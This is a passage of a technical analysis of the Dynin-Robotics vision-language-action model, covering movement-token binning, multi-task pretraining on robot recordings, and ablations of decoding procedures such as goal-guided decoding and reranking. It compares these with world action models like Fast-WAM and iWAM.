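In an invented example where movements range from −20 to +20 mm, a movement of 5 mm is rescaled to 2 × 25/40 − 1 = 0.25. With 32 bins, 32 × 1.25/2 = 20, so the movement falls in bin 20. The middle of that bin is 2 × 20.5/32 − 1 = 0.28125, which converts back to 5.625 mm. The robot would move 0.625 mm too far even if the network predicted the token correctly. With 256 bins, the movement falls in bin 160 and converts back to about 5.08 mm.

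These are the worst cases, because 5 mm lies exactly on the border between two bins. Zero also lies on a border, so with 32 bins and this range, an instruction to stay still becomes a movement of 0.625 mm. At 15 movements a second, the hand would drift more than 9 mm every second if nothing corrected it. The network can correct the drift when it replans, but rounding adds to the errors it has to correct.

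During pretraining, the first round of training on a broad range of robot recordings, the team set low and high separately for each collection of recordings. The values exclude the lowest and highest 1% of movements, so that a few extreme movements don't stretch the bins. The software cuts any larger movement down to the limit. In the example, a movement of 30 mm ends up in the last bin and comes back as 19.375 mm. The ranges differ between robots, so the same code can stand for a long movement on one arm and a short one on another.

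The loss described above does not depend on the order of the bins. If the right answer is bin 20, a network that puts all its confidence in bin 21 receives the same penalty as one that puts it in bin 3, although the arm would end up in very different places. For pretraining, the team added a second penalty, which is the distance between the recorded movement and the average of all bin centres, weighted by the network's probabilities. It counts for a fifth as much as the main loss. Adding it makes the total penalty smaller for near misses than for large errors, although the average can mislead, since a network that splits its confidence between far left and far right gets the same average as one that predicts the middle. The team normally left the second penalty out of post-training, the further training for a particular test setting.

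### More bins did not mean more successes

Pretraining used 256 bins, but the team chose a smaller number for post-training. To choose the number for VLABench, the simulated benchmark with fruit and flowers, they trained three versions with 16, 32 and 64 bins for 70,000 steps each. They measured success with direct instructions on Track 1 and with shifted instructions as the average of Tracks 3 and 4. The table also gives the average error of the predicted movements on the scale from −1 to 1, and the largest error that rounding alone could cause, which is 1/B for B bins.

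| Bins | Largest rounding error | Measured average error | Correct tokens | Success, direct | Success, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.09 | 75% | 27.84% | 25.05% |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.02 | 89% | 49.61% | 47.28% |
| 64 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 58% | 32.90% | 29.86% |

The version with 32 bins did much better on every measure. Lee and colleagues conclude that finer bins don't always help, and they used 32 for their other comparisons on VLABench after 70,000 steps. They don't establish why 64 bins did worse.

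Rounding error shrinks as the number of bins grows, so it can't be the reason. The measured error with 64 bins was about three times the largest possible rounding error, so the network must often have chosen the wrong bin. It had twice as many codes to distinguish as the version with 32 bins, and on average half as many examples of each. Without the second penalty, training also penalised a neighbouring bin as much as a distant one. Both are plausible causes, but the team tested neither.

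The result for 16 bins is stranger. Rounding to such coarse movements should make a robot clumsy, but it again can't account for all of the average error. The share of correct tokens is also surprisingly low. Each of the 16 bins covers exactly two of the 32, so merging the 32-bin network's predictions in pairs would give the correct 16-bin token at least 89% of the time on the same recordings. The network trained with 16 bins was correct only 75% of the time, so its training must have gone worse than the coarse bins alone would explain.

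The switch from 256 bins may have contributed. The team's formula numbers the bins from the start of the same block of codes however many bins there are, so the codes change meaning between pretraining and post-training, and the network had to unlearn the old meanings. With a range of −20 to +20 mm, code 20 stands for a movement of about −16.8 mm with 256 bins and +5.6 mm with 32. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping changes but don't measure the effect. The change could have slowed down all three versions, and by itself it doesn't explain why the middle one did best.

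Chance may also have affected the results, because the team reports only one result for each number of bins and no variation between training runs. Gaps of 17 to 22 points are hard to dismiss as chance, but three results are too few to show that 32 bins is the best choice in general. The team doesn't report a post-training run with all 256 bins, which would have left the meaning of the codes almost unchanged, apart from new ranges for the test setting, and could have shown how much the switch hurt performance. The team also doesn't state how many bins it used on the real arm.

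## Training on 1.33 million robot recordings with four prediction tasks

The Seoul team trained Dynin-Omni's network on robot recordings in two rounds, a broad pretraining and then a separate post-training for each test setting. The network was trained to predict movements, next frames, goal images and instructions from the recordings. On VLABench, it almost always failed without robot pretraining. Training on all four tasks during post-training also raised its success rate, though it is unclear whether this improved the network's movement predictions or only its predicted pictures.

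### Four exercises from one recording

A recording might show an arm carrying out the instruction "put the cup in the bowl" over 50 time steps, with a camera image and the arm's next movement recorded at each step. Lee and colleagues make four prediction tasks from such a recording by changing what the network is given and what it has to predict.

| Exercise | What the network sees | What it predicts |
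|---|---|---|
| Action prediction | image at step 20, instruction | movements 20 to 24 |
| Next-frame prediction | image at step 20, instruction, movements 20 to 24 | image at step 21 |
| Goal-image prediction | image at step 1, instruction | image at step 50 |
| Instruction reconstruction | several images from the recording | "put the cup in the bowl" |

The model uses the same weights for all four tasks. Each training example starts with a special token that identifies its task, because an image and an instruction could call for predicting either movements or a goal image.

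Action prediction is ordinary behaviour cloning. To predict the next frame, the network has to learn how movements affect objects, for instance that a cup rises with the gripper only if the gripper has closed around it. To predict the goal image, it has to learn what "in the bowl" looks like. To reconstruct the instruction, it has to identify the objects and infer what the arm did with them.

In the team's notation, the next frame comes one time step after the current image, although a chunk of movements usually covers five steps. If the notation is literal, only the first of the five movements has happened by that frame, so the task can teach the network little about the effects of the other four.

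The action exercise can also include a goal image as input. In training, this image comes from the end of the recording, so it is always accurate. When the robot is working, the network uses a goal image it generated itself, which may show the cup beside the bowl or the wrong cup. A network that has only seen accurate goal images may rely on them too much.

Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, dealt with this problem in a later model, π0.7, by training it on a mixture of real and generated images of the near future (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It included these images in only a quarter of the examples, because working out the movement between two known images is much easier than choosing a movement from an instruction. Lee and colleagues don't say how often their action exercise included a goal image, and they describe no training on generated goal images.

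### Many robots, seven numbers

The pretraining data come from a public collection that O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues presented in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023). They pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, covering 22 types of robot. Most recordings show a robot picking something up and putting it down, and some show skills such as wiping or assembling.

The Seoul team used 48 datasets from the collection, with 1,332,985 recordings and 65,217,081 transitions, an average of about 49 transitions per recording. A transition is one time step, consisting of an image, a movement and the image that follows.

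The robots include single arms, arms on moving bases, wheeled robots and robots with two arms. Each has its own controls, so the team converted all the movements to the seven numbers described earlier. If a robot doesn't use one of the six numbers for position and rotation, the software sets that number to zero.

O'Neill and colleagues had used the same seven numbers and warned that they align the robots only coarsely. They didn't align the coordinate axes across datasets, and the numbers could stand for positions, changes in position or speeds, depending on the original robot. The same values could therefore produce very different motions on two robots. Lee and colleagues convert and rescale each dataset separately but don't say whether they also aligned the axes. If they didn't, the network has to infer from the camera image which way "forward" is.

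The robots also record at different rates. A chunk of five movements lasts one second for a robot recorded at five movements a second, but a third of a second for one recorded at 15, so the network may have to predict much further ahead for some robots than for others.

Robots with two arms lose the most in the conversion, because seven numbers can describe only one arm's movements and a task like opening a jar takes both. The pretraining mixture had one active source with two-armed robots, which the team also reduced to seven numbers. They don't explain whether they kept one arm's movements or combined the two. If they dropped one arm, it would still appear in the images, and the network would have to predict the next frame without knowing what that arm was about to do.

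Other models keep the arms separate. *AtomEgo* (2026) describes an 80-number format that includes separate places for each arm's joints, hand position and gripper. That format can represent both hands on the jar, but it leaves many places empty when the robot has only one arm. The simpler format was enough for the Seoul team's real-arm tests, which used a single Franka arm, but it has no separate number for driving a moving base.

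When sampling training data, the software weights each dataset by its number of transitions for action and next-frame prediction, and by its number of recordings for goal-image and instruction prediction. Suppose two datasets have 1,000 recordings each, but the recordings are 20 steps long in the first and 200 in the second. Without further weighting, the network would train on actions from the second dataset ten times as often as from the first, but on goal images from both equally often.

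### Pretraining in two segments

The team controlled the balance between the exercises in two ways. They could change how often the network practised an exercise, or change the weight of its loss, which determines how strongly errors in that exercise affect the network. If a training step contains n exercises, its total loss is

total loss = (1/n) × Σ (weight × loss of the exercise).

For example, if a step has two action exercises and one of each other kind, each with a loss of 1, then with equal weights the action exercises account for 40% of the total. If the weights are instead 1 for actions, 0.2 for next frames, 0.05 for instructions and 0.2 for goal images, the total is 2 + 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 2.45, and actions account for 82% of it.

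Pretraining began with 21,800 updates that weighted all four exercises equally. The team then kept the network's parameters, restarted the rest of the training procedure, and ran another 5,800 updates with the unequal weights from the example. This second segment concentrated on controlling the robot. It also included action exercises more often, but the team doesn't give the frequencies.

Each update combined eight smaller training steps, so the 27,600 updates amount to 220,800 steps. Both segments began with a warm-up of 4,000 updates, during which the software made gradually larger adjustments to the network. The warm-up took up more than two thirds of the second segment. Lee and colleagues don't compare this plan with training in a single segment, so it isn't known whether the shift towards actions helped.

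### A separate copy for each test setting

After pretraining, the team made separate copies of the network for LIBERO, for the two VLABench tasks, and for the real Franka arm. They trained each copy on recordings from its own setting, with newly calculated movement ranges. The results therefore come from separate networks that share a training method and starting point.

The mix of prediction tasks could also differ between copies of the model. A copy could be post-trained on action prediction alone, or on all four tasks if the data allowed it. The team reports the mix for VLABench but not for the real arm, so it is unclear whether the copy that stacked the cubes was post-trained to generate images of finished stacks.

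In some post-training runs, the team added three text fields to the instruction: the smoothness of the recorded movements, the length of the recording in steps, and whether the attempt succeeded. In principle, a person could then ask the robot for a smooth and quick attempt.

The smoothness field is based on jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. If y₀ to y₄ are the positions of the arm over a chunk of five movements, in rescaled units that also cover rotation, and Δt is the time between movements, the software calculates

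jerk at step h = (y_h − 3y_{h−1} + 3y_{h−2} − y_{h−3}) / Δt³

for h = 3 and h = 4, and averages the sizes of the two results. For an arm that moves steadily through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one dimension, the top line is 3 − 6 + 3 − 0 = 0. For an arm that jitters through 0, 1, 0 and 1, it is 1 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 4. The calculation leaves out the gripper, which opens and closes abruptly even when the arm moves smoothly.

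During training, the software calculates this number from the chunk that the network has to predict, so the text contains a small hint about the answer. When the robot is working, the software instead fills in fixed values, which default to 300 for jerk and 200 for the number of steps.

These defaults have different effects in the simulators, which run at 20 movements a second, and on the real arm, which runs at 15. Because the formula divides by the cube of the time step, a jerk of 300 allows movements about 2.4 times as rough on the real arm, measured in rescaled units. 200 steps last 10 seconds in the simulators and about 13 on the real arm. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they changed the defaults for the real arm.

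The success field is even less useful. All the recordings used for it were successful, so the field always had the same value. The network had no failed attempts to learn from, so asking for success can't steer it away from anything it learned.

Ai and colleagues used similar labels on more varied data. They trained π0.7 on good and bad demonstrations, including failures, and labelled each one with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. At test time they asked for high speed, top quality and no mistakes. A version trained without the labels did significantly worse on all the tasks in that comparison, especially in successes per hour. This suggests that labels can help a network learn from recordings of mixed quality, but the recordings labelled for Dynin-Robotics were all successful.

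Extra text can also reduce a robot's success rate. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reports a test of two models in which some instructions included technical details of the simulated scene, such as camera settings. Fast-WAM, a robot controller based on a video generator (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, *Fast-WAM*, 2026), succeeded in 147 of 210 attempts with plain instructions but only 102 with the added details. The other model, π0.5, succeeded in 186 of 210 either way. The Seoul team's fields are at least relevant to the task, but the team reports no comparison with and without them, so their effect is unknown.

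### The effect of robot pretraining

To measure the value of pretraining, the team post-trained two networks for 70,000 steps each on the VLABench tasks, SelectFruit and InsertFlower. One started from the pretrained robot model and the other directly from Dynin-Omni. As before, the figure for shifted instructions is the average of Tracks 3 and 4.

| Starting point | Success, direct | Success, shifted |
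|---|---|---|
| Dynin-Omni | 3.26% | 0.70% |
| Dynin-Omni with robot pretraining | 49.61% | 47.28% |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. Dynin-Omni could already interpret images and follow written instructions, but after 70,000 steps of robot training it almost never completed a task.

Part of the advantage may come from longer training. The pretrained network had trained for 220,800 steps before post-training began, so it had about four times as much robot training in total, if the team counted steps the same way in both rounds. It also had much longer to learn the movement codes, which were new to Dynin-Omni. The team doesn't report training a network on VLABench alone for the full 290,800 steps, which would have shown how much the variety of the pretraining data mattered.

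Other models have depended less on robot pretraining. Yuan and colleagues compared several on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Motus, which also builds on a video generator, averaged 87.8% with robot pretraining and 77.3% without it. Fast-WAM reached 91.8% with no robot pretraining.

These models had two advantages over the version of Dynin-Robotics without pretraining. They started from a network that had already learned from video how things move, and Fast-WAM trained on 27,500 RoboTwin demonstrations. According to *When to Switch* (2026), VLABench provides 500 demonstrations per task, so the Seoul team would have had only 1,000 for its two tasks if it used the standard set. Dynin-Robotics evidently needed robot pretraining given the training it received, but other robot models may not.

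### Adding exercises during post-training

In another experiment, the team post-trained four copies of the pretrained network on VLABench for 70,000 steps each, using a different mix of exercises for each copy. The shares in the table show how often each exercise appeared.

| Exercises in post-training | Share of practice | Success, direct | Success, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 100% | 47.15% | 33.88% |
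| Actions and next frames | 80%, 20% | 46.01% | 39.54% |
| Actions, next frames and instructions | 75%, 20%, 5% | 49.38% | 45.29% |
| Actions, next frames, instructions and goal images | 65%, 20%, 5%, 10% | 49.61% | 47.28% |

Post-training on all four tasks did only 2.5 points better than action-only post-training with direct instructions, but 13.4 points better with reworded ones. The action-only version lost more than a quarter of its success rate when the wording changed, while the version trained on all four tasks lost very little.

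This is more impressive because the full mix contained about a third less practice at predicting movements. But the reduction might have helped. All the post-training instructions were worded directly, and a network that practises movements with the same kind of wording for too long may come to depend on it. The team could have checked this by stopping an action-only run after 65% of the steps, but they don't report such a run.

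Instruction reconstruction made up only 5% of the training, but adding it coincided with a rise of 5.8 points on shifted instructions, slightly more than the rise from next-frame prediction. Describing what an arm has done may help the network retain its language skills. However, the team added the tasks in a fixed order and changed their shares of the training each time. Goal images came last and added only 2 points, but they might have added more if the network hadn't already been training on the other tasks.

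The smaller differences could also be chance. The Seoul team doesn't report how many attempts it ran, but *When to Switch* ran 50 per VLABench task in each track. With two tasks and two tracks, that would give 200 attempts for each figure on shifted instructions, and the difference between the full mix and action-only post-training would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. Chance alone would then often produce gaps of 2 to 6 points, but rarely one of 13.4. This estimate is rough because the team's percentages don't fit exactly 50 attempts per task. It also leaves out the variation between training runs, since the team reports one result for each mix.

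### How much weight to give the extra exercises

The team then kept the full mix in the same proportions but changed the loss weights of the three extra prediction tasks together, leaving the action weight at 1.

| Weight of each extra exercise | Success, direct | Success, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.42% | 45.91% |
| 1 | 49.61% | 47.28% |
| 2 | 38.05% | 36.70% |

Halving the loss weights on the other tasks made little difference, but doubling them lowered scores by more than 10 points on both kinds of instruction. If every task had the same average loss, actions would account for 79% of the total at a weight of 0.5, 65% at a weight of 1, and 48% at a weight of 2. Training probably needs to focus mostly on actions, with the other tasks competing with them beyond some point.

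The version with doubled weights also had the smallest gap in success rate between direct and shifted instructions, at 1.35 points. This did not make it more useful, because it failed more often on both kinds of instruction.

For VLABench, the team used equal weights, whereas at the end of pretraining the three extra prediction tasks had weights of 0.05 to 0.2. The team didn't test weights that low in post-training. It also changed all three weights together, so the results don't show which task hurts performance when its weight is too high.

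### Better movements or better pictures?

The way the team tested the four versions is a more serious problem for the comparison of mixes than chance. All four used joint denoising and a goal image, a method that generates pictures and uses them to help predict the movements, but the action-only version had not practised generating pictures since pretraining.

The action-only version had therefore never practised drawing the simulated fruit and flowers of VLABench. The switch from 256 bins to 32 may have added to the problem by changing the meaning of the movement codes. The model learned to produce movements in the new codes, but it had no practice at predicting what those movements would do to the scene. Its pictures may have been poor, which could have misled its movements.

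This could explain why the gap was so much larger with shifted instructions. The network generates the goal image from the instruction. If the instruction is to pick the fruit that monkeys are famous for eating, and the network fails to link that description to a banana, it may draw an apple at the target location and then reach for the apple.

To separate the two effects, the team would have to test both versions without any pictures. It reports this only for the full mix. With shifted instructions, the known success rates are:

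| Post-training | Without pictures | With joint denoising and a goal image |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | not reported | 33.88% |
| All four exercises | 41.4% | 47.28% |

If the action-only version also reached about 41% without pictures, the extra training tasks would not have improved the robot's movements, and the whole 13.4-point gain would depend on the pictures. If it stayed at about 34%, the extra tasks would have improved the movements by about 7 points, and the pictures would account for the other 6. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result combines both effects. They could run the missing test on a network they already have, without new training.

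Yuan and colleagues ran the corresponding test on Fast-WAM. The network learns to predict both future video and movements, but during training they prevent the movement tokens from using information from the future frames, so the robot can act without generating video. They compared it with a version of the same design that had no training on future video, and with two versions that generate future video while acting. Average success was as follows:

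| Version of Fast-WAM | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on future video, acts without generating it | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Trained on future video, generates it together with the movements | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Trained on future video, generates it before the movements | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Not trained on future video | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Training on future video improved the robot's movements even when it generated no pictures while acting, raising success by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. Generating video while acting changed average success by at most 1.2 points more, lowering it slightly on RoboTwin and raising it slightly on LIBERO. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than the other versions.

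Dynin-Robotics may have benefited in the same way. Cosmos Policy did only slightly worse when trained without outcome predictions, which also suggests this. But the comparison with Fast-WAM isn't exact, because the Fast-WAM version without video training had never learned to predict the results of a robot's movements, while every version of Dynin-Robotics in the mix experiment had learned to do so in pretraining. Dropping the exercise only in post-training might matter less. Yuan and colleagues also didn't separately test common-knowledge or indirect instructions, where the extra exercises made the most difference to Dynin-Robotics.

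## Six ways to choose an action, and whether picturing the outcome helps

Training a network on future images can improve a robot's movements even if the network generates no images during a task. Dynin-Robotics can also generate images during the task. Lee and colleagues used VLABench to compare six procedures for choosing movements with the same trained network. Generating a goal image and then acting on it raised the success rate only when the procedure also used next-frame prediction.

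### One instruction, six procedures

Suppose a banana, an apple and a plate are in front of the arm, and the instruction is to put the fruit that monkeys are famous for eating onto the plate. Each of the six procedures uses the current camera image and this instruction to produce 35 movement tokens, enough for five movements.

In action-only decoding (a), the network fills in the 35 tokens over several passes and generates no image. If the network associates monkeys with bananas, the movements take the gripper towards the banana.

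Joint denoising (b) adds placeholders for the next frame, and the network fills in the frame and the movements together. Each can influence the other while both are incomplete, as in UD-VLA and MMaDA-VLA. The software puts the markers for action prediction and next-frame prediction into one sequence, so the network has to combine two skills that the Seoul team trained only separately.

In goal-guided decoding (c), the network first generates a goal image, here of the banana on the plate, from the instruction and the first camera image of the attempt. It then fills in the movements as in action-only decoding, but with the goal image as an extra input. The software can keep the goal image for the whole attempt because it doesn't depend on later camera images. This method is the team's default and the closest of the six to press accounts of a robot that pictures the result before it moves.

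Candidate reranking (d) starts with a finished chunk from action-only decoding. The software swaps the lowest-confidence tokens for others to which the network also gave a high probability, producing a set of slightly different chunks. It then uses next-frame prediction to decide whether one of them replaces the original.

The last two procedures add a goal image to joint denoising and to reranking. In goal-guided joint denoising (e), the picture of the banana on the plate stays visible while the network fills in the next frame and the movements. In goal-guided reranking (f), the software compares the chunks against the goal image.

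### How reranking decides

Reranking needs a reference picture, which stays the same for every candidate. With a goal image, that image is the reference. Without one, the network predicts the next frame once, from the original chunk, and uses that frame. The software then calculates how probable the reference picture would be if the arm carried out a candidate chunk c:

image error(c) = −(1/N) × Σ log P(image token | current image, instruction, c),

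where the sum covers the N tokens of the reference picture. A second number measures how far the candidate departs from the movements that the network originally preferred:

action penalty(c) = −(1/35) × Σ log P₀(movement token),

where P₀ is the probability that the network gave each token while it was producing the original chunk. The two add up to a score, in which α sets the weight of the penalty:

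score(c) = image error(c) + α × action penalty(c).

The software takes the candidate with the lowest score, c*, and compares it with the original chunk, c₀. It replaces the original only if both of these conditions hold:

image error(c₀) − image error(c*) ≥ δ,

score(c₀) − score(c*) > 0.

The first condition requires the candidate to lower the image error by at least a margin δ. The second stops the software from accepting a very unlikely movement for a small improvement. If either condition fails, the arm carries out the original chunk.

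The following example uses invented values and a margin of 0.05.

| Chunk | Image error | Action penalty | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.10 | 0.30 | 2.25 | 2.40 |
| Candidate | 2.00 | 0.45 | 2.225 | 2.45 |

The candidate lowers the image error by 0.10, so it satisfies the first condition at either weight. With α = 0.5, it also has the lower score and replaces the original. With α = 1, the lower likelihood of its movements counts for more, and the software rejects it. The choice of α can therefore determine whether a candidate replaces the original, but Lee and colleagues don't give the values of α and δ they used.

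Without a goal image, the reference frame comes from the original chunk. If that chunk moves the gripper toward the apple, the frame shows the gripper nearer the apple, and reranking favours movements that would lead to that frame. Reranking may correct a token that fits badly with the others, but it adds no independent evidence about which fruit to pick.

A goal image can supply that evidence if it shows the right fruit. But the network learned to predict the next frame, and the goal may be dozens of chunks away. Five movements can't carry a banana across the table and onto the plate, so every candidate is likely to have a high image error, and the choice depends on small differences between them. Cosmos Policy also compares candidates, but it avoids this problem by estimating how well the whole attempt will end, which Dynin-Robotics does not do.

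### The default did not help

The team tested every procedure with the same weights, taken from the network it had post-trained on all four prediction tasks. The last column gives the speed of the unaccelerated version in movement tokens per second.

| Procedure | Success, direct | Success, shifted | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Action-only decoding | 45.8% | 41.4% | 9.238 |
| (b) Joint denoising | 46.4% | 40.5% | 8.805 |
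| (c) Goal-guided decoding (default) | 45.6% | 38.2% | 9.208 |
| (d) Candidate reranking | 46.3% | 42.0% | 4.904 |
| (e) Goal-guided joint denoising | 49.6% | 47.3% | 8.709 |
| (f) Goal-guided reranking | 48.9% | 47.7% | 4.828 |

Drawing the goal image and then acting did no better than action-only decoding on direct instructions and 3.2 points worse on shifted ones. Combining the goal image with joint denoising, however, beat action-only decoding by 3.8 points on direct instructions and 5.9 on shifted ones, and combining it with reranking gave gains of 3.1 and 6.3 points.

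On shifted instructions, the goal image alone lowered the success rate by 3.2 points and joint denoising alone lowered it by 0.9, but using both raised it to 47.3%. Adding the two separate effects would have predicted 37.3%.

Goal-guided joint denoising was only 5.7% slower than action-only decoding, while both kinds of reranking cut the speed by almost half because the network has to score the candidates. A chunk took about 3.8 seconds with action-only decoding, 4.0 with goal-guided joint denoising and more than 7 with reranking. These measurements leave out the time needed to generate the goal image, so they understate how long all three goal-guided procedures take, though by less if the software generates only one goal image per attempt.

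Lee and colleagues give no error bars for these success rates. If each figure for shifted instructions again comes from about 200 attempts, the difference between two procedures has a standard error of about 5 points. The default's 3.2-point loss is well below one standard error, and the 5.9-point gain from goal-guided joint denoising is only slightly above it. The team would need about 570 attempts per procedure for a gain of that size to equal two standard errors. Fewer would be enough if every procedure started from the same set of scenes, but the team doesn't report whether this was the case.

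The default trails the two best procedures by 9.1 and 9.5 points on shifted instructions. These gaps are harder to dismiss as chance, although with 200 attempts they too would be just under two standard errors. All the results also come from a single trained network. This comparison therefore shows no sign that the default helps, but it is too imprecise to establish that the default does harm.

### Possible reasons

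A misread instruction can lead to a wrong goal image, which could explain why the default did worse only on shifted instructions. The wrong image, such as one of the apple on the plate, would then accompany every later chunk. The team measured the quality of its goal images on other recordings but doesn't report how often the VLABench images showed the right object. Because the network trained on accurate images, it may also rely too much on flawed ones.

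Neither explanation is enough by itself, because goal-guided joint denoising also uses generated goal images and did much better. Extra computing isn't enough either, since joint denoising and reranking without a goal image also need more computing than action-only decoding but changed success on shifted instructions by less than a point.

The next frame may connect the goal image to the movements. A picture of the banana on the plate shows little about what the gripper should do in the next third of a second. In joint denoising, the network must also generate a next frame that follows from the current image and matches the movements. The goal image shows where that frame should lead, so the frame can show a small step towards the goal. This explanation would fit the results, but the team did not test it.

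Replacing the generated goal image with a correct one would separate some of these causes. Pai and colleagues did something similar for Mimic-Video by supplying information from the real future frames. If the default succeeded far more often with correct images, image quality would be the main problem. Otherwise, the network would probably be making poor use of even a correct image.

### Fast-WAM and prediction during training

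Yuan and colleagues designed Fast-WAM to find out whether a robot needs to predict the future while it works, or whether learning to predict during training is enough. WAM stands for "world action model", a common name for models that learn to predict both future images and movements.

Many of these models generate a future first and then choose movements to fit it. If v stands for a possible future video, the calculation is

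P(movements | image, instruction) = Σ P(v | image, instruction) × P(movements | image, instruction, v),

where the sum covers all possible futures. In practice, the model usually generates one future and uses only that. Goal-guided decoding in Dynin-Robotics has the same structure, with a single final image in place of a video. Fast-WAM instead predicts the left-hand side directly.

It consists of a video generator with five billion parameters and an action network with one billion. Training hides the future frames from the action network, so the software can drop them afterwards without removing any information the network learned to use.

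Most of the benefit came from training, because the two versions that also generated video while acting had almost the same average success rate as Fast-WAM. Both were slower. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 32 movements, while the version that generated video first took 810.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In RoboTwin's standard scenes, with 100 attempts per task, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of attempts, while the version that generated video and movements together did so in 3%. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of attempts, compared with 52% and 50% for the two versions that generated video. But those two versions were better at moving the stapler onto a pad, succeeding in 85% and 89% of attempts, compared with 77% for Fast-WAM. Generating video seems to help with some tasks and interfere with others.

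These averages agree with the Seoul team's result on direct instructions, where the default and action-only decoding scored within 0.2 points of each other. But Yuan and colleagues tested Fast-WAM mostly in conditions that resembled its training. These included RoboTwin's randomised scenes, since 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations came from scenes of that kind.

### Unfamiliar scenes and tasks

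Later in 2026, three groups compared the same kinds of model under less familiar conditions, and all three found that using a predicted future helped. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, adopted Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and changed only whether the action network could use the future frames.

| Test | Success, using future frames | Success, not using them |
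|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| LIBERO-Plus, with changes to cameras, lighting, wording and other conditions | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| LIBERO, trained on 10 demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New group of tasks, no recordings | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New group of tasks, video but no recorded movements | 69.90% | 5.90% |

Under familiar conditions, the two versions were less than a point apart, as Yuan and colleagues had found. The gap grew to 14 points on LIBERO-Plus, and to 64 points when training included videos of the new tasks but no movement data for them. The 64-point gap is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers trained only the video generator on those videos, and an action network that can't use the generator's predictions could gain little from them.

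*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split with two other pairs of models. Access to the generated future raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 16.1 points in one pair and 14.9 in the other. On familiar tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, it lowered success by 2.3 and 4.0 points.

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) report the largest difference. They trained both kinds of model on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, and tested them in environments not included in the recordings. The model that generated the future first succeeded in 96.7% of simulated attempts, while Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2%. On a real arm, the rates were 80.0% and 13.3%. With 120 simulated and 60 real attempts per model, chance can't account for gaps this large. Fast-WAM often picked up objects unrelated to the instruction.

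A robot can succeed in new places without predicting the future while it works. In the same simulated test, π0.5 succeeded in 65.0% of attempts without generating any images, so Fast-WAM's collapse is not typical of all models that go directly from images and words to movements. But π0.5's developers trained it differently and on other data, so its result doesn't show how much a predicted future would have added.

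These findings seem to conflict with the Seoul team's result, because the default procedure of Dynin-Robotics did worse when the test moved away from the training conditions. The type of change may explain part of the conflict. LIBERO-Plus and the DROID tests mainly change what the robot sees, but the shifted instructions in VLABench change the wording, and a network that misreads an instruction will predict the wrong outcome.

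But predicted futures have helped with new wording. On LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found that a model that used a generated future succeeded in 98.0% of attempts with reworded instructions, compared with 94.7% for Fast-WAM trained in the same two stages. Those instructions may have been easier to understand than descriptions that depend on common knowledge. The models in that study also predicted the next frames, while Dynin-Robotics by default uses only a picture of the outcome.

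### How much of the picture a robot needs

A predicted future's usefulness may have little to do with how it looks. Tang and colleagues tested this by altering the generated future inside two trained models while the robot was working. Adding strong noise to the content changed the predicted movements by less than 1% and barely affected the success rate. Swapping the order of the two future time slots lowered the success rate by 6 to 11 points on the familiar tasks and by 24 to 32 points on LIBERO-Plus.

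The models evidently used the order of events more than the exact images. This may be another reason for the weak result of goal-guided decoding, since a single goal image contains no sequence. Goal-guided joint denoising adds a second moment between the present and the goal. The explanation fits goal-guided reranking less well, because reranking uses only the goal image as its reference and did about equally well.

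Zhou and colleagues found that future frames don't need to be recognisable to help. They took a model trained to use generated video and stopped updating the video after the first of ten passes, when the future frames were still pure noise. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this model beat the version without future frames by 8 to 90 points, depending on the test. Running the other nine passes added at most 1.8 points. Pai and colleagues had seen a similar effect in Mimic-Video.

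A single pass can be useful because the network starts predicting the outcome before any picture is ready, and the action network can use those intermediate calculations. Zhou and colleagues built Simple-WAM around this idea and trained it mainly for that first pass. It succeeded in 79.5% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 67.7% for the version that generated complete video. It also ran 3.8 times as fast.

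However, when Kapoor and colleagues used one pass over random noise to train an action network on DROID, a more varied set of recordings, the network succeeded in less than 3% of simulated attempts. They attribute this to a mismatch during training between the recorded movement and the future that the random noise corresponds to. For example, a recording may show the gripper taking a pair of tongs by the hinge, while the noise corresponds to a future in which the gripper takes them by the arms. The action network then has to learn the recorded movement from information about a different one.

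Their model, iWAM, removes the mismatch by running the video generator backwards. A generator based on flow matching links each starting noise to one particular future, so the process also works in reverse. Training has three steps:

1. The video network converts the recorded future into the noise that would have produced it.
2. It makes one pass from that noise back towards the future.
3. The action network learns to predict the recorded movements from the calculations inside that pass.

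When the robot is working, there is no recorded future, so the software draws random noise and runs only the forward pass. In the DROID simulation, iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of attempts, close to the 96.7% for the model that generated the full future. A faster variant reached 91.7% with about a sixth of the delay. On the real arm, that variant succeeded in 85.0% of attempts, compared with 80.0% for full generation, a difference of only three successes in 60.

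*GlanceWAM* (2026) describes a different way to limit the computation spent on generating future frames. Its model predicts a frame further ahead only occasionally, while the action network keeps running at its own faster rate. During training, the action network receives future frames at random distances and learns how far ahead each one is, so it can keep using a prediction as it goes out of date. A similar method could suit Dynin-Robotics, whose goal image always comes from the start of the attempt and doesn't indicate how far away the goal is.

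### Predicting features instead of pictures

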